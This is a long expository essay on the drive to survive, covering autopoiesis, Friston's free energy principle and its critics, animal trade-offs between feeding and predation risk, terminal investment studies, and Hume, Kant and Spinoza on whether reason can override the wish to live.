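The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela focused on how a system is organised. They called a system autopoietic, or self-making, if its processes continually produce the components that carry them out, including a boundary. The definition has no formula. A bacterium meets it because its enzymes build the membrane and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. The rabbit also meets it because it keeps renewing its gut lining.

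A candle flame partly meets the definition of autopoiesis because its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it makes neither the wax nor the wick. A hurricane's winds likewise speed up the evaporation that powers it, but build nothing that holds it together. A thermostat makes none of its own parts. Autopoiesis therefore classifies the four examples correctly, which England's bound does not.

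Autopoiesis identifies what is alive, but a living thing could conceivably have no drive to stay alive. Suppose a cell rebuilt its membrane and enzymes at a fixed pace while it drifted into a patch of poison. It would keep making itself until it died, without responding to the poison. A drive requires some response to threats. *Information and Self-Organization II* lists how life began, how it evolves and how it maintains itself as three separate questions for biology, and assigns autopoiesis only the last. How a cell maintains itself is a separate question from why its particular responses tend to keep it alive.

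### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has made the most ambitious attempt to derive self-maintenance from mathematics. His "free energy" is a statistical quantity, not the kind of energy stored in sugar.

Friston's argument depends on the idea of a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once one knows the blanket's state, learning about the outside reveals nothing more about the inside. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) gives the surface of a cell as an example. He divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

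Now suppose that such a system lasts long enough for the share of time it spends in each state to settle down. Some of its states will then be common and others rare. Random disturbances keep pushing it towards the rare ones, so if the pattern is to last, something must on average carry it back. Friston calls the improbability of a sensory state *s* its surprise, −ln *p*(*s*|*m*), where *m* is the system in question. He shows that one can describe the movement back as lowering the quantity

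*F* = −ln *p*(*s*|*m*) + *D*.

Here we treat the system's internal states as if they encoded a guess about what is outside. *D* measures how far this guess is from the best guess the sensory states support. Because *D* is never negative, *F* is never less than the surprise. Lowering *F* therefore improves the guess and limits the surprise, so the system looks as if it is working out what is outside and acting to stay in its usual condition.

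Friston first argued that living systems must minimise free energy because otherwise they could not exist. He conceded that this was somewhat tautological and reversed the argument, saying that anything that exists, given a Markov blanket and settled statistics, will look as if it minimises free energy.

Friston illustrated this with a simulation of 128 interacting particles. He labelled the eight most interconnected ones internal and found that their activity predicted the movements of some distant particles. When he stopped the internal particles, or those in the blanket, from influencing the electrochemical states of their neighbours, the structure fell apart. He takes this as evidence of self-maintenance. But particles in his model attract one another only when their electrochemical states are in step, so cutting the influence between them removes what holds the cluster together, just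 as dissolving the mortar would make a brick wall collapse.

Friston excludes the candle flame because gas leaving its surface destroys any pattern of interaction almost at once. The thermostat is harder to exclude, since it has a sensor, an internal state and a switch that acts on the room. Later versions of the principle are broader. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* applies it to any "thing" that reaches a steady state away from equilibrium, which would seem to include hurricanes. Friston accepts that low entropy alone does not make something alive, since a stone has it too. He adds that organisms move among many states while returning to a limited number of them, but the switch on a thermostat also does this.

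Some papers treat the free energy principle as a theory of motivation. *A Hybrid Human-Neurorobotics Approach to Primary Intersubjectivity via Active Inference* refers to a "fundamental drive for existence" from which the mathematical properties follow. This reverses Friston's argument, which starts with systems that persist and describes how they must behave on average. Such systems need not have any disposition to protect themselves.

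### The dark room

The best-known objection to the principle is that an animal that wanted to minimise surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unpredictable would happen to it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats the objection and adds that such a life would be a biological dead end.

Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that surprise is always relative to a model, meaning the creature's expectations about the states it will be in. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* formally defines the quantity to minimise as *H*[*S*|*m*], the long-run surprise given the creature's model, rather than *H*[*S*], the unpredictability of its sensations as such. If a person's model gives a probability of 0.5 to an ordinary week and 0.0001 to a week in total darkness (invented figures), the ordinary week has a surprise of about 0.7 and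 the dark week about 9.2, however monotonous it is. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might expect the dark room. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives Godfrey-Smith much the same answer.

The reply works only if the creature has the right expectations. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* attributes the innate ones, including aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar, to natural selection. The mathematics would also allow a creature that expected to starve and minimised its surprise by starving. No such creatures exist because they would have left no descendants. The principle can describe how an animal stays within its expected states, which is close to what biologists call homeostasis, but natural selection is needed to explain why the animal expects states in which it can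 live.

### Description and mechanism

A second criticism concerns the blankets themselves. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s as a tool for reasoning about probabilities. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates his use of them with a burglar alarm that reacts to movement. A burglar or a cat may cause the movement, and a power surge may also set off the alarm. In this model, the blanket around "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge, because once those four are known, nothing else in the model helps to infer whether anything moved. The blanket is a set of variables in the model, not a physical object in the house.

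Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Friston and his followers often do something like this with organisms, starting with a statistical boundary in a model and ending with a real boundary between an agent and the world. Bruineberg and colleagues propose calling the first a "Pearl blanket" and the second a "Friston blanket", and conclude that the second needs philosophical premises that the mathematics cannot supply.

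The published replies disagree about how serious this problem is. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as real things. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Bruineberg and colleagues were too lenient, since even real blankets would not establish what Friston's supporters need them to. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* finds that, among the linear systems it examines, only a very narrow class has the statistical structure the principle requires. Living things are not linear systems, so this result does not refute the principle for them, but it weakens the claim that the principle holds for nearly everything.

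*How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?*, from 2025, offers a more recent defence. It compares the principle to the principle of least action, from which physicists can derive the path of a thrown ball, and no longer presents it as a mechanism. This answers Bruineberg and colleagues well, but it also means the principle no longer explains a drive, since a ball's path obeys least action without the ball having any drive to land in a particular place.

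The philosopher Kathryn Nave objects on biological grounds. Her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) argues, according to MIT Learn's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"* (2026), that theories built on stability do not suit organisms, which are inherently unstable. A thermostat that stops regulating the room is still a thermostat, whereas a bacterium that stops working falls apart. In The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?* she favours constraint closure, an idea derived from autopoiesis. The structures that channel energy through an organism, such as membranes and enzymes, depend on one another for their continued production. This explains well why a bacterium depends on its own activity to continue existing, but it doesn't yet explain why the bacterium swims away from what would harm it.

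### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert come closer to a drive, because they ask whether a system uses information about its surroundings to go on existing. They begin with a measure of how far a system still exists, which they call viability and define as its negative entropy, *V* = −*S*. Next they imagine many copies of the system, each in its own surroundings, and swap them around so that what is inside each copy no longer matches what is outside. They let the original and the scrambled copies run for the same length of time. The value of the information is the viability that the scrambling costs:

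Δ*V* = *S*(scrambled) − *S*(actual).

Rocks moved from one field to another crumble no faster. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cold air would be about as strong an hour later, and a candle flame burns equally well in the next room. But birds that remember where they hid food would often die if they woke up in a different forest. For a bacterium that follows a chemical gradient to food, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a version of the test that continuously scrambles the incoming information.

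In a small model, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places and knows which one holds food. This knowledge is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The agent can eat from the neighbouring places without moving, so it gains nothing from knowing which of the middle three has the food. Only 1.37 bits matter to its survival. Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability by 22.1 bits, about 9.5 times the minimum needed to acquire that information.

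Whether a thermostat's temperature readings have value depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Scrambling them will not make the thermostat fall apart any sooner, so they have no value if the system is the thermostat alone. They become valuable if the system is the whole house in a cold winter, because they may keep the pipes from bursting.

The choice of viability function matters just as much. A robot vacuum cleaner with a flat battery is still in one piece, so on the entropy measure it gains little from knowing where its charger is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider defining viability as the probability that a system can carry out its self-maintenance. The vacuum would score well by that standard because it badly needs the information, although it has no drive to survive. They accept that the scientist chooses the function, and that low entropy doesn't guarantee that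 a system is still the same thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They suggest that scientists might choose the boundary and timescale objectively by looking for those that make the information most valuable, but leave this to later work.

A high score therefore shows that a system depends on information to last. A drive would also need to persist across different kinds of threat, but the measure covers only the circumstances the scientist includes.

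### What selection adds

The *Trigona* bees that bite an intruder until they die show the gap between physics and biology. A worker uses information about the intruder in a way that shortens her life, so its value to her is negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe systems with negative values as behaving "pathologically", and give the example of a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. But the bee is not a mutant. Under Hamilton's rule, the benefit to the nestmates she protects also counts, and the same information has a positive value if the system is taken to be the whole colony. Selection favours the colony over the bee as the system that has to last, but nothing in thermodynamics does.

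Every organism needs a supply of free energy, must export the entropy it produces, and usually has to spend energy to find out about its surroundings. These physical limits apply equally to organisms with and without a drive to survive.

Selection requires more than replication. *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021) holds that replicators growing exponentially in a closed system do not undergo it. The paper studies an open system from which replicators are constantly washed out, and derives a link between a replicator's fitness and the free energy it dissipates. In such a system, a variant that copies itself too slowly disappears, so differences in behaviour can affect which variants survive. Swimming away from sugar takes a bacterium about as much energy as swimming towards it, but bacteria mostly swim towards it because the ones that did so left more descendants.

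## How animals weigh survival against other goals

Most animals have to risk being killed several times a day in order to feed. A rabbit, for example, must leave its burrow to eat, which exposes it to foxes. If it only avoided foxes it would starve, and if it only ate and hid it would leave no offspring, so it must sometimes put other goals ahead of safety. Biologists have worked out when an animal should do this, and have traced some of the brain circuits involved.

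### Hunger, thirst and fear

An animal's body works only while its temperature, blood sugar, water content and several other variables stay within certain ranges. Keeping them there is called homeostasis. It works largely by feedback, which means that when a variable drifts too far, the body pushes it back. For example, a person who gets too hot sweats until they cool down.

Hunger is partly a feedback loop of this kind. In mammals, a group of cells at the base of the brain, the AgRP neurons, responds to hormones that reflect the body's energy supply. During a fast, the hormone leptin falls and ghrelin rises, and the neurons become more active. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes the traditional account, in which this activity drives the animal to look for food until eating restores the hormone levels and quietens the neurons. Switching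 the neurons on artificially can make an animal eat intensely, and silencing them stops it eating. Animals find the stimulation unpleasant if there is no food around, according to *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa*.

Feedback starts only after something has gone wrong, so animals also adjust their bodies in advance of need, which Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer named "allostasis" in 1988. A bird fattens before it migrates, and a person's blood pressure rises around the time they wake up, before they have to stand. Thirst usually fades within minutes of drinking, well before most of the water has reached the blood. Hunger is also partly anticipatory. In hungry mice, the AgRP neurons quieten within seconds of the animal seeing or smelling food. Fear is anticipatory almost by definition. A frightened rabbit's heart speeds up before the rabbit starts to run, and it flees before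 the fox has hurt it.

These systems share one body, which can usually do only one thing at a time. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* suggests that they probably compete for control of behaviour and never operate in isolation. A strong need can also weaken other needs. Hungry animals tend to grow and reproduce less, become less sensitive to pain and explore more, as *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* explains. When food is scarce, they also take greater risks and forage in unfamiliar places.

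Illescas-Huerta, Ramirez-Lugo and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict Test Battery for Studying the Act of Facing Threats*, showed how thirst competes with avoiding harm. They put rats on a safe platform above a metal grid, with a bottle of sweetened water at the far end. During training, stepping onto the grid brought a mild electric shock that lasted until the rat climbed back up. The two groups of rats differed only in how much they needed the water. Rats that had plenty of water at home learned to stay on the platform, while thirsty rats learned to step down and drink.

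### The asset-protection principle

In 1994 the mathematician Colin Clark proposed a general rule for such choices, the asset-protection principle. The asset is the animal's reproductive value, or expected future offspring. Death destroys the whole asset, so an animal with a high reproductive value has more to lose and should take fewer risks. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* points out that "risk" here means the danger of being killed, whereas in economics it often means a wide spread of possible outcomes.

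Suppose an animal can either hide in complete safety or go out to feed. Let *V* be its reproductive value, *m* the chance that a predator kills it while it is out, and *g* the number of extra offspring that the food would allow it to have. If it hides, it can still expect *V* offspring. If it feeds, it has a chance of 1 − *m* of surviving to have *V* + *g* offspring, and otherwise it has none. Feeding leaves more offspring on average when

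(1 − *m*)(*V* + *g*) > *V*.

Subtracting (1 − *m*)*V* from both sides gives (1 − *m*)*g* > *mV*, so the animal should feed when

*g* > *mV*/(1 − *m*).

Suppose a feeding trip carries a 2% chance of death (*m* = 0.02) and yields food worth a tenth of an offspring (*g* = 0.1). An animal that can expect 10 more offspring should hide, because the food is worth less than its threshold of 0.2/0.98, or 0.204. With the same predator and food, an animal that can expect only 2 more should feed, because its threshold is 0.041. Feeding and hiding are equally good at a reproductive value of 4.9.

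The chance of death depends on the animal's surroundings and on how long it stays out. Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015), in *The ecology of human fear*, set out a formula for it by the biologists Steven Lima and Lawrence Dill:

*m* = 1 − e^(−*αdT*),

where *α* is how often the animal meets predators, *d* is the chance of dying in each encounter and *T* is the time it spends exposed. An animal that meets a predator every two hours on average, dies in one encounter in a hundred and feeds for four hours has an *αdT* of 0.5 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.02, which gives a chance of death of almost exactly 2%. It could halve the danger by coming home after two hours. Animals therefore don't have to choose between full safety and full exposure, and can adjust how much risk they take.

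Real animals can rarely hide without risk. If the animal with 10 expected offspring had a 2% chance of starving while it hid, it could expect 9.8 offspring from hiding and 0.98 × 10.1, or about 9.9, from feeding, so it should go out. Hunger can therefore make a risky trip the better way to stay alive, and an animal that then walks past a fox's den to feed isn't acting against self-preservation.

Similar reasoning applies to running away. *Escape behavior* (Cooper and Blumstein, 2015) explains that staying put becomes more dangerous as a predator gets closer, but fleeing interrupts feeding, courtship or whatever else the prey was doing. Models based on this trade-off have been highly successful at predicting when prey start to flee. *Should I stay, or should I go* models nesting birds and adds the value of the brood. A parent should flee sooner if it can expect many offspring in later years,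 and let the predator come closer if its present brood is worth more.

### Testing the principle

Reinhardt (2002), in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon*, states two predictions of Clark's model. Animals should become more averse to danger as they accumulate assets, and they should generally accept more danger later in the foraging season, presumably because they have less time left to make up for a missed meal. These predictions can conflict, since an animal that has fed well all summer has a lot to protect by autumn but little time left.

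*Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish* supports the first prediction in adult sand knifefish. On moonlit nights, which are riskier, adults in poor condition took more risks than adults in good condition. Juveniles showed no detectable difference, as the researchers had predicted. Most adults breed in a single season at the end of their lives, so a thin adult can't put off breeding until it has recovered. The adults and juveniles are not fully comparable, because the researchers manipulated their condition for different lengths of time. It is also hard to tell from thin fish alone whether they take risks because *V* is low or *g* is high, since a meal is worth more to a thin fish than to a fat one.

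The evidence from yellow-necked mice is less favourable. *Body mass and sex, but not breeding condition and season* tested how much wild mice explored an unfamiliar open space. Exploration varied with body mass and sex but not with breeding condition or season, although the last two should affect how many offspring a mouse can still expect.

The principle also seems to imply that bold and cautious animals will become alike over time. An animal with few assets takes risks, gains food if it survives, and so has more assets to protect. In the example above, an animal that started with a reproductive value of 4.5 would reach 4.9 after four successful trips, and another trip would no longer make it better off. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* argues that the animals need not become alike, because the gains from everyday risks may be small compared with the initial differences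 between individuals. An animal that started with a value of 2 would need 29 successful trips to reach 4.9.

### Terminal investment

In the foraging example, an animal that dies gets no benefit from the food. Breeding is different because offspring can outlive a parent. If the gain *g* is safe even when the parent dies, the animal should act when *g* + (1 − *m*)*V* is greater than *V*, which simplifies to

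*g* > *mV*.

For small risks this is almost the same as the first rule, but it also allows for certain death. When *m* is 1, an animal following the foraging rule would never go out, whereas a parent following the breeding rule would die if the act added more offspring than it could otherwise expect. A male redback spider eaten by the female is an example.

Biologists use the term "terminal investment" for the less extreme prediction that an animal unlikely to live much longer should put more into breeding now, even if this shortens its life. In one experiment, researchers vaccinated female house sparrows, which set off an immune response without making them ill. The vaccinated birds were more likely to lay a replacement clutch and raised larger nestlings, as if the immune response were a sign that they might not live to breed again.

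An animal facing a less drastic threat is likely to recover, so it should save its energy and breed later. Above some level of threat, it should switch from saving itself to breeding. Older animals should switch at a lower level because they have less time left to breed.

Foo, Lagisz and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of immune challenges on the mean and variance*, combined the results of 96 papers on 54 species, from crustaceans to mammals. They included only experiments that triggered the immune system with something harmless, such as dead bacteria or a nylon implant, because a live infection might reduce breeding simply by making the animal ill, or the parasite might alter its host's behaviour for its own benefit.

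On average, the challenged animals invested slightly less in reproduction, by 3% to 5% depending on which of the paper's two figures is used, but the difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier review had concluded that the evidence for terminal investment was substantial, but it had counted the studies that found a significant effect without combining the sizes of the effects. In the new analysis, reproductive output, which includes the number of eggs and offspring, clearly fell, by about 9%, the opposite of what terminal investment predicts.

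Old animals increased their investment by about 18%, but this increase was not significantly different from zero. It was based on only 33 of 506 measurements, most of which seem to have come from insects. Old animals did differ significantly from young ones, as the threshold account predicts, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Foo and colleagues used another standard measure of effect size. Short-lived species, which should have less future to protect, did not respond more strongly than long-lived ones.

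Foo and colleagues also looked for a subtler sign of a threshold. If some animals in a group respond to a threat by breeding more and others by breeding less, the average may hardly move, but the animals should differ more from each other. Variation increased by roughly a tenth, but a second method of analysis did not confirm the increase. In theory, terminal investment might be uncommon because breeding itself damages the body, so an animal that breeds harder under threat may lose more of its remaining life than it gains in offspring.

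*Age, but not an immune challenge, triggers terminal investment* (Rutkowski, Foo and colleagues, 2023) tested the threshold directly in Pacific field crickets. The researchers injected males with one of three doses of a bacterial cell-wall component, or with a control solution, either 10 or 20 days after the males became adults. Twenty days is about three-quarters of an adult's usual lifespan in that laboratory. A day later, the researchers recorded the males' courtship calls and matings and weighed their sperm packets. They predicted that old males would increase their reproductive effort at a low dose, and young males only at a high one.

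The prediction failed here, because age and dose interacted in only two measures of calling, and not consistently. Young males given the lowest dose made fewer calls in their first bout than untreated young males. Old males given the lowest or highest dose had more bouts than untreated old males, but those given the middle dose did not. The study was small, and the highest dose was not just a harmless signal, since 16 of the 50 males that received it died before the mating tests.

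Old males produced heavier sperm packets regardless of dose, which fits the simpler idea that animals invest more in reproduction as they age. They also called more slowly, either because their muscles were deteriorating or because they had diverted energy from calling to sperm. But their partners laid no more eggs than younger males' partners, and no larger share of the eggs hatched. Rutkowski and colleagues collected eggs for only eight days and let each female mate once, so they could have missed a benefit that appears only when the sperm of several males compete.

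Reproductive value is therefore better at explaining why natural selection should favour risk than at predicting what a particular animal will do. One reason may be that an animal can't observe how many offspring it will have, so it has to rely on cues such as hunger, age and signs of infection, which may be misleading.

### How defence changes as a threat approaches

An animal's defences also depend on how close the danger is. Mobbs and colleagues describe a scheme by the psychologists Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester that divides an encounter with a predator into four stages. At first the animal is somewhere safe, such as its nest. When it goes out to feed, it becomes more vigilant even though no predator is in sight. If it notices a predator that hasn't attacked, it often freezes, which makes it harder to see and lets it gather information. Once the predator attacks, it runs, or fights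 if it can't escape. Rats behave similarly when an experimenter moves them closer to a cat. At a distance they freeze, or flee if there is a way out, and close up they panic and may attack.

According to Mobbs and colleagues, different parts of the brain dominate at different stages of a threat. While danger is only a possibility, the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, help the animal imagine encounters and plan around them. When a threat appears, the amygdala and other regions help assess it and direct an escape. During an attack, control shifts towards the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain that produces fast, largely fixed reactions such as bolting and fighting. This region evolved before the prefrontal cortex. The two are closely connected, so the shift is gradual.

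Mobbs and colleagues suggest that people rely unusually heavily on the flexible, planning end of this range. They also describe evidence that strong arousal may impair the prefrontal cortex. If both claims are right, people should find it easiest to reason about a danger while it is far away. Someone deciding in March whether to join a dangerous expedition in June can reflect more easily than someone who has just heard an avalanche.

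### Rats between food and a cat's smell

Engelke, Zhang and colleagues looked for the brain cells that determine whether a rat approaches food or avoids danger when the two conflict (*A hypothalamic-thalamostriatal circuit that controls approach-avoidance conflict in rats*, 2021). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets whenever a light and a tone came on. On the test day, the researchers put a piece of paper soaked in cat saliva near the food dish. Laboratory rats react strongly to the smell even though they have never encountered a cat.

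The rats froze, kept away from the dish and poked their heads out to check for danger. They pressed the lever much less than rats exposed to a neutral smell, even the next day, when the cat smell had gone. Rats that had fasted for 72 hours froze less and checked for danger less than rats that had fasted for 24 hours, but they were just as reluctant to seek food. Under the simple foraging rule, hungrier rats should return to the lever sooner, unless the danger seemed so great that even three days' hunger could not outweigh it.

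The researchers focused on cells in a small region of the thalamus that contain a stress-related chemical called CRF. These cells receive signals from a part of the hypothalamus that responds to predators, and send signals to the nucleus accumbens, which helps control how hard an animal works for rewards. Recordings suggested that the conflict itself activated these cells. When the cat smell was present, 10 of 26 responded to the cue for food, compared with 11 of 70 other cells nearby.

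To test whether the cells influenced the rats' behaviour, Engelke and colleagues used a virus to give the cells an artificial receptor that let an injected drug silence them. Rats with silenced cells avoided the food area less, spent more time near the dish and pressed the lever more, although they froze and checked for danger as much as before. Silencing the cells made no difference when only the cat smell or only the food was present. When the researchers instead activated the cells with light, without any cat smell, the rats pressed the lever less and avoided the side of a chamber where the light came on.

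Silencing the cells that carry signals from the hypothalamus to this region had a different effect. The rats froze less, avoided the smell less and checked for danger less, but they did not go back to pressing the lever. Other inputs must therefore help suppress food seeking. The two results also show that a rat's visible fear is partly separate from its willingness to seek food, since a rat can look less afraid and still not work for food, or work for food while it still freezes. The groups were small, mostly between seven and eleven rats, so the exact role of each group of cells is less certain than the general finding that this circuit affects the choice.

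### Trade-offs without reflection

Animals often act against self-preservation, in the sense that they accept a higher chance of death for the sake of something else. A parent bird may stay on its nest as a predator approaches, and a well-fed animal may leave cover to look for a mate. Animals can make these trade-offs without reflective reasoning. Natural selection has shaped how strongly hunger, fear and the urge to breed affect behaviour, and an animal acts on whichever is strongest in the circumstances. *Risk allocation in a freshwater gastropod* notes that even single-celled organisms, which have no brain, can balance competing needs.

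A rat facing an electrified grid may meet two of the three conditions for an override. In another task, Illescas-Huerta and colleagues trained hungry rats to cross a 60-centimetre grid for food while a noise warned them of shocks. Rats in such conflicts typically move back and forth, dip their heads and stretch forward before they cross, which suggests that they are still afraid when they do. But assessing the danger of a grid is not reflective reasoning, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the rats considered their own fear. A low dose of diazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, made them hesitate less and go for the reward more readily when there was a conflict, but did not affect their choices when there was none. The drug presumably changed the balance between fear and hunger without giving the rats any new reason to cross.

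The trade-off account could become untestable if biologists chose *V* and *g* after seeing what an animal did, because some pair of values would fit almost any behaviour. The researchers who tested crickets and mice avoided this by predicting in advance which animals should take more risks or invest more, and the predictions partly failed. Those failures aren't evidence of reflection either, because a cricket that ignores a cue about its remaining lifespan probably hasn't reasoned its way to doing so.

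## Whether reason alone can oppose the wish to live

A rat crosses an electrified grid when its hunger outweighs its fear. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that people who believe reason has overcome their passions are likewise moved by another passion. He accepted that people can act against a strong wish to live, but thought that only another desire could make them do so. About fifty years later, Immanuel Kant argued that reason alone could.

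### Hume's argument

Philosophers had long described a combat between reason and passion, which reason ought to win. Mattey, in a commentary on *Of the influencing motives of the will*, traces the idea back at least to Plato's *Republic*. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), tried to show that no such combat can take place. His main argument has five steps:

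1. Reason can only work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discover causes and effects. Either way, it produces beliefs.
2. A belief moves nobody unless it concerns something they already want or fear.
3. So reason alone cannot move anybody to act.
4. Only an impulse in the opposite direction can hold back a passion, and any such impulse could have produced an action if it had been the only one present.
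5. So reason alone cannot hold back a passion.

Hume gives the example of a merchant who adds up his accounts. The arithmetic affects what he does only because he wants to pay his debts. Similarly, if the engineer in the flooding compartment works out that another ten minutes of pumping will save the passengers, this will keep him there only if he cares about them. The fourth step treats motives as forces, so whatever can keep the engineer at the pumps despite his fear could also have brought him there if he had felt no fear. Hume has already argued that reason alone cannot do that.

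Hume also argues that a passion cannot be false. A belief represents the world, but a passion represents nothing, any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. Reason detects falsehood, so it has nothing to correct in a passion. A passion is unreasonable only when it depends on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. Hume concludes that it would not be contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. By the same argument, someone who would sacrifice everyone else to stay alive has made no mistake in reasoning.

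A fear can persist after reasoning has shown it to be groundless. In the *Treatise*, Hume describes a man who hangs from a high tower in an iron cage and trembles although he knows that he cannot fall. Hume's claim elsewhere in the book that passions give way without opposition as soon as we see that they depend on a mistake is therefore too strong.

The most disputable step in Hume's argument is the claim that beliefs alone don't motivate anyone. This is plausible for beliefs about arithmetic or pumps, but less obviously true of a belief such as "I ought to stay". The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986) that Hume's conclusion about motives depends on his view of what reason can discover. If reason can also discover principles about how to act, those principles might motivate a rational person, and nothing in Hume's argument rules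 this out.

### Calm and violent passions

Hume thought that people who feel their reason has defeated their fear are mistaking a calm passion for reason. In his view, some desires produce so little emotion that we know them mainly by their effects, and we confuse them with reasoning because reasoning also produces little emotion. Violent passions, such as terror at an immediate threat, are easy to notice. Hume described strength of mind as the tendency of calm passions to prevail over violent ones.

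On this view, the engineer overrides his drive to survive when his concern for the passengers, a calm and lasting desire, is stronger than his violent terror.

Hume lists the love of life among the calm passions, along with benevolence and kindness to children, so the wish to live can override another passion or be overridden by one. A patient who is terrified of an operation may lie still for the surgeon because she calmly wants to live. A man in a rage may attack an armed stranger because the violent passion has overcome his calm love of life, and nobody would say that reason made him do it.

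Hume's theory still allows reasoning to override the wish to live, because the engineer's reasoning, together with a desire, can determine whether he stays. Hume denies only that reasoning could have kept him there if he had not cared about anything that staying would achieve.

### Kant's gallows

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant uses two examples to argue that reason can oppose even the wish to live. In the first, a man claims that his lust is irresistible. Kant thinks he could obviously control it if he knew he would be hanged outside the house as soon as he had satisfied it. In the second, the man's ruler orders him, under the same threat, to give false testimony against an honourable man. According to Kant, the man might not dare to say whether he would overcome his love of life and refuse, but he must admit that he could.

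Hume could accept Kant's example about lust, because there one passion defeats another. In the example about testimony, the man has to overcome his love of life, and Kant gives him no stronger desire to do it with, only the awareness that he ought to refuse.

Kant's use of a lie in the gallows example is typical of him. Timmermann (2025), in *Introduction*, calls truthfulness his "go-to duty", and Mertens (2016), in *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, explains that Kant thought a lawful state impossible without it. Mertens also thinks the position Kant defends in his notorious essay against lying from philanthropy is indefensible. The gallows example doesn't depend on that position, because the lie would destroy an innocent man, and even people who approve of many other lies would condemn it.

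The example does not show that anyone would refuse. A man may know that he ought to refuse and still testify falsely, disapproving of his drive without overriding it. Kant claims only that the man could refuse, and he infers this from the fact that the man ought to. But someone who doubts that he could face the gallows may use the same principle to conclude that he has no such duty. Kant answers that our awareness of the moral law is a "fact of reason", which forces itself on us and cannot be derived from anything more basic. This may satisfy people who already share that awareness, but it gives no argument to anyone else.

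A follower of Hume can agree that the man might refuse, but would explain the refusal by his passions. He might pity the accused, feel horror at becoming a false witness, or care what his children will think of him. If these passions are calm, he will mistake them for reason. Hume would also expect the man to be uncertain about what he would do, since few people know which of their passions would be stronger in sight of a gallows.

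Kant's partial reply is that nobody can feel remorse for breaking a duty without first recognising the duty, so the wish to avoid remorse cannot be the source of morality. This is a good argument against the view that the man refuses only to spare himself remorse. It doesn't work against the suggestion that he refuses out of pity, because pity requires no idea of duty.

Hume's view risks becoming true by definition, because if the man refuses, Hume's followers can always say that he must have wanted to. Thomas Nagel pointed out in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that a desire we attribute to someone merely because they acted for a reason may itself result from their recognising that reason. If so, the desire cannot explain why the reason moved them. Hume's followers therefore need separate evidence of the desire, such as how the man behaved before. Kant's followers face a similar difficulty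 because they would have to show that no hidden desire moved him. Kant himself admitted in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we can never be certain of this.

Kant thought reason could require someone to go on living when they no longer want to, as well as require someone else to risk a life they badly want to keep. In another of his examples, a man driven to despair by misfortune can still ask whether ending his life would be contrary to his duty to himself, and Kant concludes that it would.

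### Spinoza and Hobbes on the limits of reason

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza thought that reason could never oppose the wish to live. He held that each thing, so far as it depends on itself, strives to persevere in its being. He called this striving *conatus* and considered it the essence of a thing rather than one desire among others.

Spinoza argues in Part 4 of his *Ethics* (1677), some sixty years before Hume, that only a stronger, contrary emotion can control an emotion. He thought that knowledge of what is good cannot restrain a fear merely by being true, but that such knowledge is also always an emotion, a pleasure or pain that we are conscious of, and so has some force. This force is often weak, because nearby dangers affect us more than distant ones.

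For Spinoza, reason can oppose the fear of death but not the conatus, each thing's striving to preserve its own being, because reason "makes no demands contrary to nature" and requires everyone to preserve themselves. His "free man", who lives by reason, thinks of death less than of anything else. An engineer who controls his panic so that he can find the right valve would be expressing his conatus better than one who runs away.

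Spinoza therefore concludes that nobody takes their own life from the necessity of their own nature. He attributes every suicide to outside causes, including physical force, a tyrant's command and hidden causes that disorder the imagination. The last roughly fits the modern finding that mental disorder is present in most suicides, though Spinoza unfairly calls people who take their own lives weak-minded.

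Spinoza thinks it is as impossible for a person to strive by nature not to exist as for something to come from nothing. Programmed cell death seems to be a counterexample, unless he treats the whole body as the individual. But treating it that way risks making his claim true by definition.

Spinoza's example of someone who dies at a tyrant's command is the Roman philosopher Seneca, whom the emperor Nero ordered to die. Spinoza says Seneca accepted a lesser evil to escape a greater one, and elsewhere he says that reason recommends doing this. Some critics have therefore treated Seneca's death as an exception to Spinoza's low opinion of suicide, and Maceci takes it as the model of a rational suicide on Spinoza's terms. But Seneca's reason need not have opposed his wish to live, because Nero had left him no way to go on living and he could choose only among the remaining evils.

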